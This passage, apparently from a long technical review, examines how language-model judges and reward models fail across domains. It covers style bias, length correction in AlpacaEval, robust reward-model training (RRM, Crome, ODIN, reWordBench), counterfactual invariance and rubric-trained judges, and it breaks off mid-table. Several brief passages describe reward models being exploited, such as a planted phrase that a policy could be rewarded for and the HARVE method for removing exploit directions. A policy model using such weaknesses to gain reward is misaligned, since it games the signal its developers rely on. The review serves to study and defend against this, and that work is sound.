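Judges can also fail because they cannot answer the question correctly themselves. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this with the VERDICTS dataset, which combines 160 questions written by finance professionals with 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. (They found that 15 of the 40 published MT-Bench reference answers were wrong or badly reasoned.) Six models answered all 200 questions, and people labelled each answer as correct or incorrect.

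Five of the models then acted as judges, choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer. The table shows their agreement with the human labels (Cohen's kappa), separated by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. A "reference" is a correct answer written by a person.

| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, with reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, with reference |
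|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

A correct reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.30 to 0.83 on questions that judges had answered wrongly, even though the answers being judged stayed the same. This suggests that the low agreement without a reference was not just due to those questions being harder. Unlike a rewriting test, this comparison changes the information available to the judge and keeps the style fixed. A reference makes judging easier in any case, so the improvement does not prove that lack of knowledge caused every error, but it does show that the style of the answers was not a major obstacle.

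The reference had to be correct. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references for the questions it had answered incorrectly, its kappa fell to 0.16. The style of the reference mattered less, since GPT-4o's answers that experts had verified worked almost as well as answers written by people.

Missing knowledge may also explain much apparent self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* replaced a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one set of reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B put the chance that its own wrong answer was better than a correct one at 33.5% on average. The average was 7.6 points higher for other models' wrong answers, so Llama was apparently not favouring its own style. Some other judges still favoured their own answers after this correction.

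Studies in specialist fields fit the same explanation but test it less directly. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared answers to 25 questions in each field. Experts agreed with language-model judges 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Whether those rates are poor depends on how often the experts agreed with each other. The figures are for overall preference, which can reflect clarity or empathy as well as accuracy.

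In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal chamber. None passed the written part, and automated judges often disagreed with the official examiners. Among other weaknesses, the models cited the law incorrectly, which a judge may miss unless it knows the law or can look it up. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* found that smaller judges failed to track numbers and terminology in oil-drilling reports, even when given several separate criteria. None of these three studies varied the style of the texts, so style may also have contributed to the failures.

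Missing knowledge is a weaker explanation for *RealMath-Eval*, where the judges had a reference solution and a rubric for both sets of answers.

### Which falls does style explain?

The best evidence that style is the cause comes from experiments in which researchers rewrote text and performance dropped, as it did for the HarmBench judge on stories and for many reward models on RM-Bench. The evidence is much weaker for drops between naturally different collections of text. *RealMath-Eval* tested the style explanation directly, and rewriting corrected only a small share of the bad grades. Researchers have not run a comparable test on the other large drops. Training on extra biomedical judgments improved COMET, but it could have learned about style, content or the graders' standards from them. A simple preference for one model's style cannot explain the judges' mistakes in the shelf-life experiments,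 because those experiments paired answers by the same model.

In *TASTE*, hiding the research question helped models on some pairs. The proposals' wording stayed the same, so style was not the obstacle for those pairs. A rewriting test may be impossible for creative writing, because style is often part of its quality.

Making an evaluator less sensitive to style should therefore help most when it can already interpret the content correctly and applies the right standard. It will not fix errors caused by a lack of financial knowledge or by deducting the wrong number of marks for a missing step.

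## Can sensitivity to style be trained or corrected away?

Developers can make an evaluator less sensitive to style by adjusting its verdicts, changing its instructions, or training it differently. Each approach has worked in some tests. But an evaluator can become less sensitive to style without becoming more accurate, and most of these tests use altered copies of familiar texts rather than texts from a new domain.

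### Subtracting the effect of style from the results

AlpacaEval is an automated benchmark for chatbots. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 requests with a baseline model's answers, and the chatbot's score is its win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change this score. GPT-4 Turbo was also the baseline, so its usual win rate was 50% by definition. Asking it to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking it for as much detail as possible raised the win rate to 64.3%.

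Their solution is to estimate the effect of length by logistic regression and then remove it. A simple version of the formula is:

P(i beats j) = σ(βᵢ − βⱼ + γ·Δstyle)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The β values are the strengths of the two chatbots, Δstyle is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is the effect of that difference on the verdict. After fitting the formula to many comparisons, researchers set Δstyle to zero to estimate how often chatbot i would win if the answers matched in style.

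Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B 60% of the time, and A's answers average 400 words while B's average 200. One way to measure the difference in length is as a share of the total, which is 200/600 = 0.33. If γ is 1.5, length adds 0.50 to the sum inside σ. A win rate of 60% corresponds to a sum of 0.41, so the difference in strength is 0.41 − 0.50 = −0.09. At equal length, A would win about 48% of the time.

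The version Dubois and colleagues used also accounts for the difficulty of each request and limits the effect of very large differences in length. It narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

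Human votes can be corrected for style in the same way. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang controlled for length and for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had by far the largest effect. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the method to emotional tone.

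This approach can overcorrect, because longer answers may also be better. An answer that shows its working is longer and more likely to be correct, and the regression will attribute some of that quality to length. If a third of the 0.50 in the example came from better content, A's corrected win rate would be 52% instead of 48%, and A would rank above B again.

The correction can also go wrong when a chatbot's answers vary too little in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating the effect of length requires both long and short answers from every model, which AlpacaEval does not check. Developers could exploit the correction by cutting short all the answers likely to lose, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%.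 A penalty on large length effects reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

AlpacaEval's correction learns from the judge's own verdicts, so a user could refit it in a new domain without collecting human labels. But without those labels, the user could not tell how much of the judge's preference for longer texts was justified.

### Changing the judge's instructions

*Judging the Judges* compared nine ways of instructing and running a judge. To measure style bias, it used 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and the other in plain prose. The bias is the share of pairs in which the judge chose Markdown minus the share in which it chose prose, averaged over both orders of presentation. Style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while the bias towards the first of two identical answers was at most 0.04.

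The study also measured the judge's agreement with people on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. One strategy asked the judge to reason step by step. The "combined" strategy added a rubric and ran the judge twice with the answers in opposite orders, recording a tie if the verdicts differed.

| Judge | Style bias, basic prompt | Agreement, basic prompt | Agreement, step by step | Agreement, combined |
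|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

The paper made 20 comparisons against the basic prompt, so a few would look significant by chance. Claude's and Gemini Flash's gains from the combined strategy were still significant after correcting for this. Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning stayed significant under one statistical test but not another, so the paper sometimes reports three significant gains after correction and sometimes two.

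The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points even though Claude's style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, so these gains did not come from removing style bias. For Gemini Flash, part of the gain probably came from calling more ties. People called 24% of the pairs ties, while Flash called 4% ties with the basic prompt and 16% with the combined strategy.

Step-by-step reasoning partly reduced style bias, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro. It also led GPT-4o, which had been neutral about padded answers (−0.04 on a similar scale), to prefer them (0.26).

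The best strategy also depended on the test set. On LLMBar, one answer is always clearly better, so recording a tie is always wrong. The combined strategy had been Llama's best on MT-Bench, but it lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%.

The experiments date from April to June 2025, and newer judges may behave differently. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes two more direct methods and applies them to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The first adds a warning about a specific bias to the prompt, and the second has the judge check its initial verdict for bias and reconsider. The second method depends on the judge identifying what influenced its verdict. This could be a problem, because the judges studied by Marioriyad and colleagues rarely mentioned the labels that had changed their verdicts.

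### Training on altered pairs

Developers can also change the data that a reward model learns from. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for robust reward model, adds training pairs that reuse answers from other questions. Suppose the data include one question about renewing a passport and another about cooking pasta. In the new pairs for the passport question, a passport answer beats a pasta answer, even if the pasta answer is longer and better formatted, and two pasta answers count as a tie. This makes length and formatting less useful for predicting which answer wins.

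This method requires neither a list of stylistic features nor any rewriting. It raised a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on Chat Hard, a set of subtler chat comparisons, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the method effective.

Liu and colleagues then added "Sure, here is the response:" to about a tenth of the preferred training answers, so that a reward model could learn to reward the phrase itself. When they used the reward models to pick the best of several new answers, RRM chose answers with the phrase less often than an ordinary reward model did.

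However, RRM's accuracy on maths and code fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Some of that drop may reflect the loss of the boxed-answer shortcut in RewardBench's maths questions rather than worse judgment. A more basic limitation is that learning to reject off-topic answers, which are easy to spot, does little to help a reward model distinguish correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that adds harder comparisons to the training data. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible, and the better version is labeled as preferred. Crome also matches pairs of answers with unrelated questions and labels each pair a tie. It keeps only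 the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The training loss treats the two kinds of pair differently. If d is the difference between the two scores, the losses are:

loss for a preference = −log σ(d)

loss for a tie = −½ × [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

When one answer is preferred, the loss falls as that answer's score lead grows. When the answers are tied, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, if their scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 if they differ by 2. Training therefore pushes tied answers towards the same score, however much their styles differ.

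Crome's best reward model scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM trained on the same preference data. Its largest gains over RRM were in safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points), while it gained only 1.3 points on Chat Hard. This suggests that Crome helped partly by teaching the model more about content. When Srivastava and colleagues used the open model Gemma 3 27B for rewriting instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Crome's gains over an ordinary reward model shrank by about a third.

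### Training for consistent scores

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, penalise a reward model directly for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently. Their loss for each training answer is:

loss = (R(y) − s)² + α × (R(y) − R(y′))²

R is the reward model's score, s is the score in the training data, y is the answer and y′ is a paraphrase of it by Llama 3 70B. A larger α puts more weight on consistency, and the researchers mostly used α = 10. Giving every text the same score would make the second term zero but the first term large.

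To test the result, they altered RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as adding typos or extra spaces. They usually altered both answers in a pair, so any damage to style would affect both.

| RewardBench subset | Original texts, ordinary training | Original texts, consistency training | Altered texts, ordinary training | Altered texts, consistency training |
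|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues report that their method reduced the fall in accuracy on Chat Hard from 16.6 points to 8.7. But slightly more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original texts. On the safety questions, the method reduced accuracy on both versions.

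The lower scores on the original texts may partly reflect the loss of shortcuts. When Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats in RewardBench's maths problems so that the wrong answer was boxed, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. Consistency training also helped with alterations that the model had not seen in training, reducing the average drop on Chat Hard from 17.1 points to 8.9.

### Separating length from quality inside the model

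*ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training fits the sum of the two to human preferences, with an added penalty:

penalty = |corr(quality output, length)| − corr(length output, length)

The penalty pushes the quality output to have no correlation with length and the length output to follow length closely. After training, developers discard the length output and use only the quality one. This method removed almost all of the correlation between score and length.

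Liu and colleagues compared two reward models, ODIN and RRM, by training a chatbot with each. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the ODIN chatbot won 48.3% of comparisons and the RRM chatbot won 52.5%, while a chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model won 33.5%. On MT-Bench, the ODIN chatbot scored slightly higher than the RRM chatbot (8.39 to 8.31 out of 10).

ODIN's experiments covered only length, which is easy to measure. Developers would need a way to measure every other feature they wanted to remove, and many aspects of tone or phrasing have no obvious measure. Removing correlation also leaves nonlinear relationships in place, such as a preference for medium-length answers.

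*HARVE* (2026) instead edits an already trained reward model. It compares the model's internal representations of good answers with those of answers designed to exploit it, then removes the directions linked to the exploits from the weights that produce the score. Without further training, this made eight reward models harder to exploit. The method depends on having examples of the relevant exploits.

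### When should a score be independent of style?

An evaluator can have scores that are uncorrelated with style and still react to it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the ideal more precisely. An evaluator f is counterfactually invariant to style if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for every pair of styles z and z′, where X(z) is the text as it would have been in style z with everything else unchanged. Such an evaluator would pass any perfect rewriting test.

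Ordinary datasets do not contain every text in every style, so developers cannot directly train an evaluator to give a text the same score in any style. But they can enforce a statistical pattern that such an evaluator must produce. Veitch and colleagues prove that the correct pattern depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

For example, the text causes the label when people read product reviews and vote on whether they are helpful. Suppose that people who buy books tend to write more positive reviews and also vote more generously. Positive reviews then get more votes even if their tone does not make them more helpful. In this case, an invariant evaluator's scores should be independent of tone.

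A film review's label can cause its text, because a viewer may choose a star rating and then write a review to match. In that case, the evaluator's scores should be independent of style among reviews with the same rating, but not necessarily across all reviews. The same condition can apply when the text causes the label, if the link between label and style comes from how people selected the data.

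Using the wrong condition can do a lot of damage. In the earlier example of the school, the scores of an evaluator that uses only its reading of the argument, x, are still correlated with style, because better-presented essays tend to be better argued. To remove this correlation, the evaluator would have to use:

score = x − 0.8·s

This evaluator penalises good presentation, so it would fail a rewriting test. On essays from the same school, its scores correlate at 0.31 with true quality, compared with 0.71 for x alone. Pairwise accuracy falls from 75% to 60%.

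ODIN's penalty enforces the same kind of overall independence for length. This could be right for human preferences, where the text causes the label. But if good answers are longer because they contain more useful information, the penalty may be too strong.

Veitch and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant evaluator with the lowest error in the old domain has the lowest error of any invariant evaluator in the new one. They allow the non-causal link between style and the label to change, but assume that the causal relationships and the overall distribution of labels stay the same and that some further conditions hold. The result does not apply if the new domain has a different criterion, and it does not imply that an invariant evaluator always beats one that uses style.

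### When style is part of the criterion

The main objection to these methods is that style is sometimes part of what an evaluator should measure. Li and colleagues accept that style is part of human preference, so Chatbot Arena offers rankings both with and without style control.

Developers can exclude only some features. Veitch and colleagues note that whether a correlation is spurious depends on the application, so someone has to decide in each case. A developer of a translation metric might remove the effect of length but keep that of fluency. Statistical correction and ODIN make this fairly easy because they act only on the features that developers choose. Crome uses a language model to select the qualities that matter.

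RRM and consistency training are less selective. RRM treats two off-topic answers as equal even if one is much better written. Consistency training would be a particularly bad choice for judging fiction, where a paraphrase can ruin the prose.

The features worth excluding can also differ between domains. In *Judging the Judges*, Gemini Pro and Claude always chose Markdown for maths answers (a bias of 1.00). For creative writing, their biases were 0.25 and 0.00 respectively, and GPT-4o preferred plain prose (−0.45). Some of this difference may be reasonable, because structure helps more in a technical answer than in a story. A correction based on the average bias would be too weak for maths and too strong for creative writing.

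The judges' preference for Markdown was probably too strong overall. In a check of 30 pairs, two people chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73–97%. But the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, and one of them was the paper's author. A much larger study would be needed to tell how much weight formatting deserves in each domain.

### Altered copies and new domains

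Srivastava and colleagues tested reward models on altered copies and on a different benchmark. All three models in the table started from Gemma 2 9B and were trained on the UltraFeedback preference dataset.

| Training method | New pairs from UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Altered copies of RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

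Both methods helped more on the altered copies of RewardBench than on the original. RRM gained 4.7 points over ordinary training on the copies and 1.3 on the original, while Crome gained 12.7 and 6.6. Results on altered copies can therefore greatly overstate the benefit for texts that differ naturally.

Crome's 6.6-point gain is encouraging because its accuracy on UltraFeedback barely changed. But the gain does not show that style was the obstacle, since Crome also adds many new examples of good and bad content. The study did not include a reward model trained on RewardBench's own kinds of text for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the loss from dataset shift Crome recovered.

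*Judging the Judges*, a more recent comparison, changes only the prompt. Prompting Gemini Pro to reason step by step reduced its style bias by 0.16, but raised its agreement with people by only 0.2 points on MT-Bench and did not change it on LLMBar. GPT-4o already had little style bias, yet its agreement with people on MT-Bench was about the same as Gemini Pro's. *HARVE* covers both high-stakes domains and general settings and reports that its edits preserve general ability, which is a weaker result than improving accuracy in an unfamiliar domain.

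A direct test would hold one domain out of training and compare reward models trained with and without altered pairs. Some of those pairs would differ only in style, to separate its effect from that of content. Researchers would then test each model on the held-out domain and on altered copies of familiar texts, and compare the results with those of a model trained on the held-out domain. If the style-only pairs improved performance on the copies but not on the held-out domain, sensitivity to style was probably not the main reason for the drop in performance there. The same design could test domain-adversarial training, which tries to stop a model from using features that identify the domain.

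## Does training against a fixed criterion help an evaluator transfer?

Most evaluators have to work out for themselves what their training labels reward. A reward model learns that people preferred one answer to another but not why, so it may give points for headings when people actually liked the advice. One proposal is to state the standard explicitly and train the evaluator to apply it. The verdict then depends on three things:

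verdict = J(question, text, rubric)

The rubric for soundness of argument stays the same when the school in the earlier examples sets a new essay topic. If the school decides to grade spelling instead, it can change the rubric and keep the evaluator.

Developers have tried two ways to train evaluators that transfer. Some have experts label every training text by a single criterion. Others train on many criteria and put the relevant rubric in the prompt each time, hoping the evaluator will learn to follow any rubric.

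An evaluator can still learn shortcuts when its training texts are labelled by a fixed criterion. In the worked example about the school, the evaluator relied heavily on style even though its labels were the essays' true quality. A fixed criterion can keep labellers' tastes from affecting the labels, but it cannot change which features are correlated in the training texts.

### From Prometheus to current judges

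Prometheus, which did badly on other teams' tests, was an early judge trained to score responses against a rubric. *CSPF* (2026) describes two successors. Prometheus 2 can also choose between two responses, using criteria the user supplies, and R3 is a family of reward models designed to work with any rubric and explain their scores. More recent systems also train a model to write the rubric.

A judge trained on rubrics doesn't necessarily benefit from being given one. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested Rubric-RM-4B, a small rubric-trained judge, with and without rubrics it had written itself. The paper also tested Qwen3-4B, a general model of the same size, with the same rubrics. On RewardBench 2, the judge picks the best of four responses, so random guessing would score 25%.

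| Judge | Rubric | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Written by Rubric-RM-4B | 47.6% | 74.3% |
| Rubric-RM-4B | Written by Rubric-RM-4B | 51.3% | 71.7% |
| Rubric-RM-4B | None | 56.5% | 78.7% |

With the same rubrics, the trained judge did better than the general model on one benchmark and worse on the other. It did best on both with no rubric. The rubrics may have been poor, in which case following them faithfully would make a judge less accurate.

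### A judge trained on expert ratings of arguments

In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested the single-criterion approach. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an open language model, to predict an expert's overall rating of critiques in LMCA, the collection of arguments about philosophy and AI safety.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains an example that shows why this is difficult. It is an argument meant to derive the moral conclusion that Bertie ought to marry Madeline from two facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that he ought to, and all her beliefs are true. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection sounds convincing but fails, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while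 Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts gave 0.95 or more to a critique that objected instead to the second premise, on the grounds that "all her beliefs" includes her moral ones.

LMCA normally has a model reason at length before it rates a critique, and averages several attempts because the ratings vary. The new judge outputs one digit from 0 to 9 with no written reasoning. The researchers read off the probability that the model assigned to each of the ten digits and calculated the expected value:

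rating = 0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + … + 9·p₉

If the model gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the rating is the weighted average, 7.4. This takes one pass through the model and involves no random sampling. Training is also easier because experts only have to supply a rating, not an explanation.

Training only on the expected value would have a flaw. A model that gave 0 and 9 equal probability would have an expected rating of 4.5, the same as one that hesitated between 4 and 5. The researchers therefore trained the whole set of probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, m:

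targetₖ ∝ exp(−(k − m)²/(2σ²))

loss = −Σ targetₖ × log pₖ

The width of the curve, σ, determines how lightly the loss penalises near misses. With a width of 1 and an expert rating of 7, the target probabilities would be about 40% for 7, 24% each for 6 and 8, and 5% each for 5 and 9. Experts are uncertain about their own ratings, so it makes sense to penalise a prediction of 6 much less than a prediction of 1.

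The researchers changed the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this means learning 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Having fewer numbers to adjust makes it harder, though not impossible, for a model to memorise a small dataset.

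### How much did the ratings improve?

The main measure is a weighted ranking error. For two critiques of the same text, the error is zero if the judge ranks them in the same order as the expert. Otherwise it is the difference between the expert's two ratings. Reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2 gives an error of 0.7, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02. The final figure averages over pairs and then over texts. Random ratings had an error of 0.173 on the 2025 version of the dataset, so an error of 0.11 is worse than it may seem.

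Before training, Qwen's error was only slightly higher when it didn't reason first (0.108) than when it did (0.100). The increase was larger for Claude Opus 4.8, from 0.050 to 0.065.

The researchers then split the data into training and test sets in five ways. After three passes through the training data, the judge beat the original Qwen on English critiques in all five splits. It closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. One lucky split can't explain this result, though the five results aren't independent because the splits drew on the same collection.

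Three passes were too few. The researchers trained again on one split for twelve passes, using 262 critiques instead of 343 because they set some aside for validation.

| Test language | Original Qwen | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The error fell by about half in English and by 44% in Mandarin, even though the judge had trained on the English critiques. However, three passes of training made the Mandarin ratings worse on two of the five splits. The researchers did not repeat the longer training on those two splits, so the evidence for transfer to Mandarin comes mainly from one split.

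### Did the judge learn the criterion or a new shortcut?

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. On one test split, 100 critiques had an expert rating of 0.1 or less. The table shows how the judge rated them before and after training.

| Author of weak critique | Number | Average rating before | Rated 0.9 or more before | Rated 0.9 or more after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
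| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original Qwen may have scored critiques highly for fluent or confident writing rather than for good arguments. Another possible reason is that the dataset's makers had used judges to find model-written critiques that were hard to rate, so the dataset included some because judges overrated them.

The fall to 0% could also have happened because the judge learned to give lower ratings overall. The average expert rating in the 2025 dataset was just above 0.3, and a judge that learned this would rarely give 0.9 to anything. The figures do not include how often the trained judge gave 0.9 to good critiques. But lowering all ratings uniformly would leave the ranking error unchanged, so the judge must also have learned something about which critiques were better.

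The trained evaluator might have learned to recognize who wrote the critiques. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques in their dataset are disproportionately weak, while their own long critiques are nearly always strong and have a distinctive style. They suspect that an evaluator could score well just by noticing such differences. Training might therefore have replaced a bias toward the style of language models with a bias against it, which would also lower the error on new critiques from the same collection.

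To check for this, the researchers tested the judge on rewritten critiques. It kept its advantage over the original Qwen, so it probably hadn't just memorised particular wordings. But rewriting had also barely changed the original Qwen's ratings, which suggests that whatever misled it had mostly survived, and a new shortcut could have survived too. Length and level of detail are obvious candidates for such a shortcut, and both would also survive translation into Mandarin.

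A better check would be to measure the ranking error on model-written critiques alone. If training reduced the error there as well, recognising the author could not explain the reduction.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the judge learned the rubric or one person's way of applying it. Cooper supplied ratings for 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 dataset. Oesterheld also rated 209 of them, and the two experts applied similar but not identical standards. On a weighted average of the rubric's dimensions, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139, while GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208.

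Finally, the researchers tested new critiques, rewritten ones and translations, but no new subject area. A direct test would train the argument judge on, say, ethics and decision theory and hold out every argument about politics. *Our Own Jev* (2026) used this kind of split when training small decision models with a similar recipe, keeping a task family, a topic and a language entirely out of the training data.

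### A separate judge for each criterion

Judges trained on a single criterion can do well on data similar to their training data. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) fine-tuned a separate version of Qwen3-8B for each of six criteria. These six judges averaged 90.4 on an F1 scale, 11.8 points more than Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of four larger models. But the test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples, and the larger models had not been trained on it. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of knowing the domain and doesn't test whether the judges transfer to a new one.

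### The same criterion in different words

A rubric is only one way of wording a criterion. A school could describe the top grade as "a well-supported argument" or "an argument backed by good evidence" and mean the same thing. An ideal evaluator would give the same verdicts under both wordings, but its verdicts would change if the school graded spelling instead of evidence. Developers need to test for both behaviors, because an evaluator that did not use the rubric at all would also give the same verdicts under both wordings.

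In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers on the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", but left the descriptions unchanged. They converted the new scores back by subtracting them from 6 (or from 11 on a ten-point scale) and compared them with the original scores.

Judges also vary when they repeat the same task, so the researchers subtracted that variation:

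reversal effect = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

Gemma-4-31B gave the same scores to 97.7% of summaries when it repeated the task but to only 80.8% when the scale was reversed, a drop of 16.9 points. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%, a drop of about 4 points. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale lowered agreement in 34 of 35 cases, and by more than 2 points in 30. Larger models were not reliably better, since the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had a larger drop than the 27-billion one on four of the five benchmarks.

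The results show that a judge can respond to the numbers on a scale as well as to their stated meaning. They don't mean that judges are useless with ordinary scales, because a scale on which 1 is the best score is unusual and some people would make mistakes with it too. Exact agreement also treats a change from 4 to 3 the same as a change from 5 to 1. Averaging the normal and converted scores made the result depend less on the direction of the scale, without reducing agreement with people.

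### Training on varied rubrics

If judges react to wording, one remedy is to vary the wording during training. Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) tried this in *Reliable to Expressive* with a judge that decides whether a chatbot's answer is safe. They started with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and about 28,000 examples that used a fixed, human-curated rubric.

For variety, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write a separate rubric for each of about 27,000 other examples. Given the question, the answer and the correct label, GPT-4.1 wrote criteria that would justify the label. They then used another prompt to apply each rubric to its own example, and discarded the rubric if the verdict was wrong.

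The order of training mattered. Lim and colleagues trained the judge with only the fixed rubric for the first two passes through the data, then raised the share of examples with individual rubrics by ten percentage points per pass, reaching 80% in the tenth. They compared this curriculum with mixing both kinds of example from the start.

Every judge graded the same 520 answers about financial topics under three rubrics: whether the answer carries out a harmful behaviour, whether it breaks a stated policy, and whether it helps someone commit financial wrongdoing. The range is the difference between a judge's best and worst accuracy across the three.

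| Judge | Harmful behaviour | Stated policy | Financial wrongdoing | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, no extra training | 91.4% | 85.2% | 86.0% | 6.2 |
| Trained on the fixed rubric | 93.2% | 91.7% | 92.4% | 1.4 |
| Trained on both kinds, mixed | 92.8% | 89.8% | 89.2% | 3.6 |
| Trained with the curriculum | 94.2% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 0.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier | 75.0% | 59.6% | 84.2% | 24.6 |

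Lim and colleagues argue that a judge trained on a single rubric tends to memorise superficial signals and fail when the rubric changes. Their results support this only weakly. Training on the fixed rubric reduced Gemma's range from 6.2 points to 1.4, which is most of the total improvement. Varied rubrics, when added carelessly, undid some of that improvement.

The further improvement from the curriculum may be partly chance. With 520 answers, the margin of error on a single accuracy of 94% is about 2 points, and a range of 0.8 points amounts to about four answers. (Most of the accuracies for the trained judges do not correspond to a whole number of answers out of 520, so they may be averages over several runs.)

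A small range may mean that the judge interpreted all three rubrics as describing the same harm, or that its verdicts followed its training regardless of the rubric. This test can't distinguish the two because the human labels were the same under all three rubrics. Researchers would also need to use a rubric that should reverse some verdicts, such as one that allows general explanations of how fraud works, and check that those verdicts change.

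Another risk is that the rubrics contain clues to the correct label, which GPT-4.1 knew when it wrote them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of rubric artifacts, found that the text of rubrics in two benchmarks helped predict judges' verdicts even without the answers. A judge trained on rubrics with such clues could learn to guess the label from them instead of reading the answer, which may be one reason the mixed training did worse.

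### Using a rubric without training

Developers may not need to train a judge if a general model can apply a rubric from its prompt. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared five ways of prompting with a rubric on student essays, answers to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and records of AI agents trying to order DNA. Experts had scored every item.

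The simplest method put the whole rubric in one prompt. Other methods had a language model rewrite the rubric in more detail, or broke the rubric into smaller criteria and combined the results. The most elaborate method automatically tuned the prompt on answers written by another language model. The table gives GPT-4.1's average error as a fraction of the scoring scale, so lower is better.

| Collection | Plain rubric | Rewritten rubric | Smaller criteria | Tuned prompt |
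|---|---|---|---|---|
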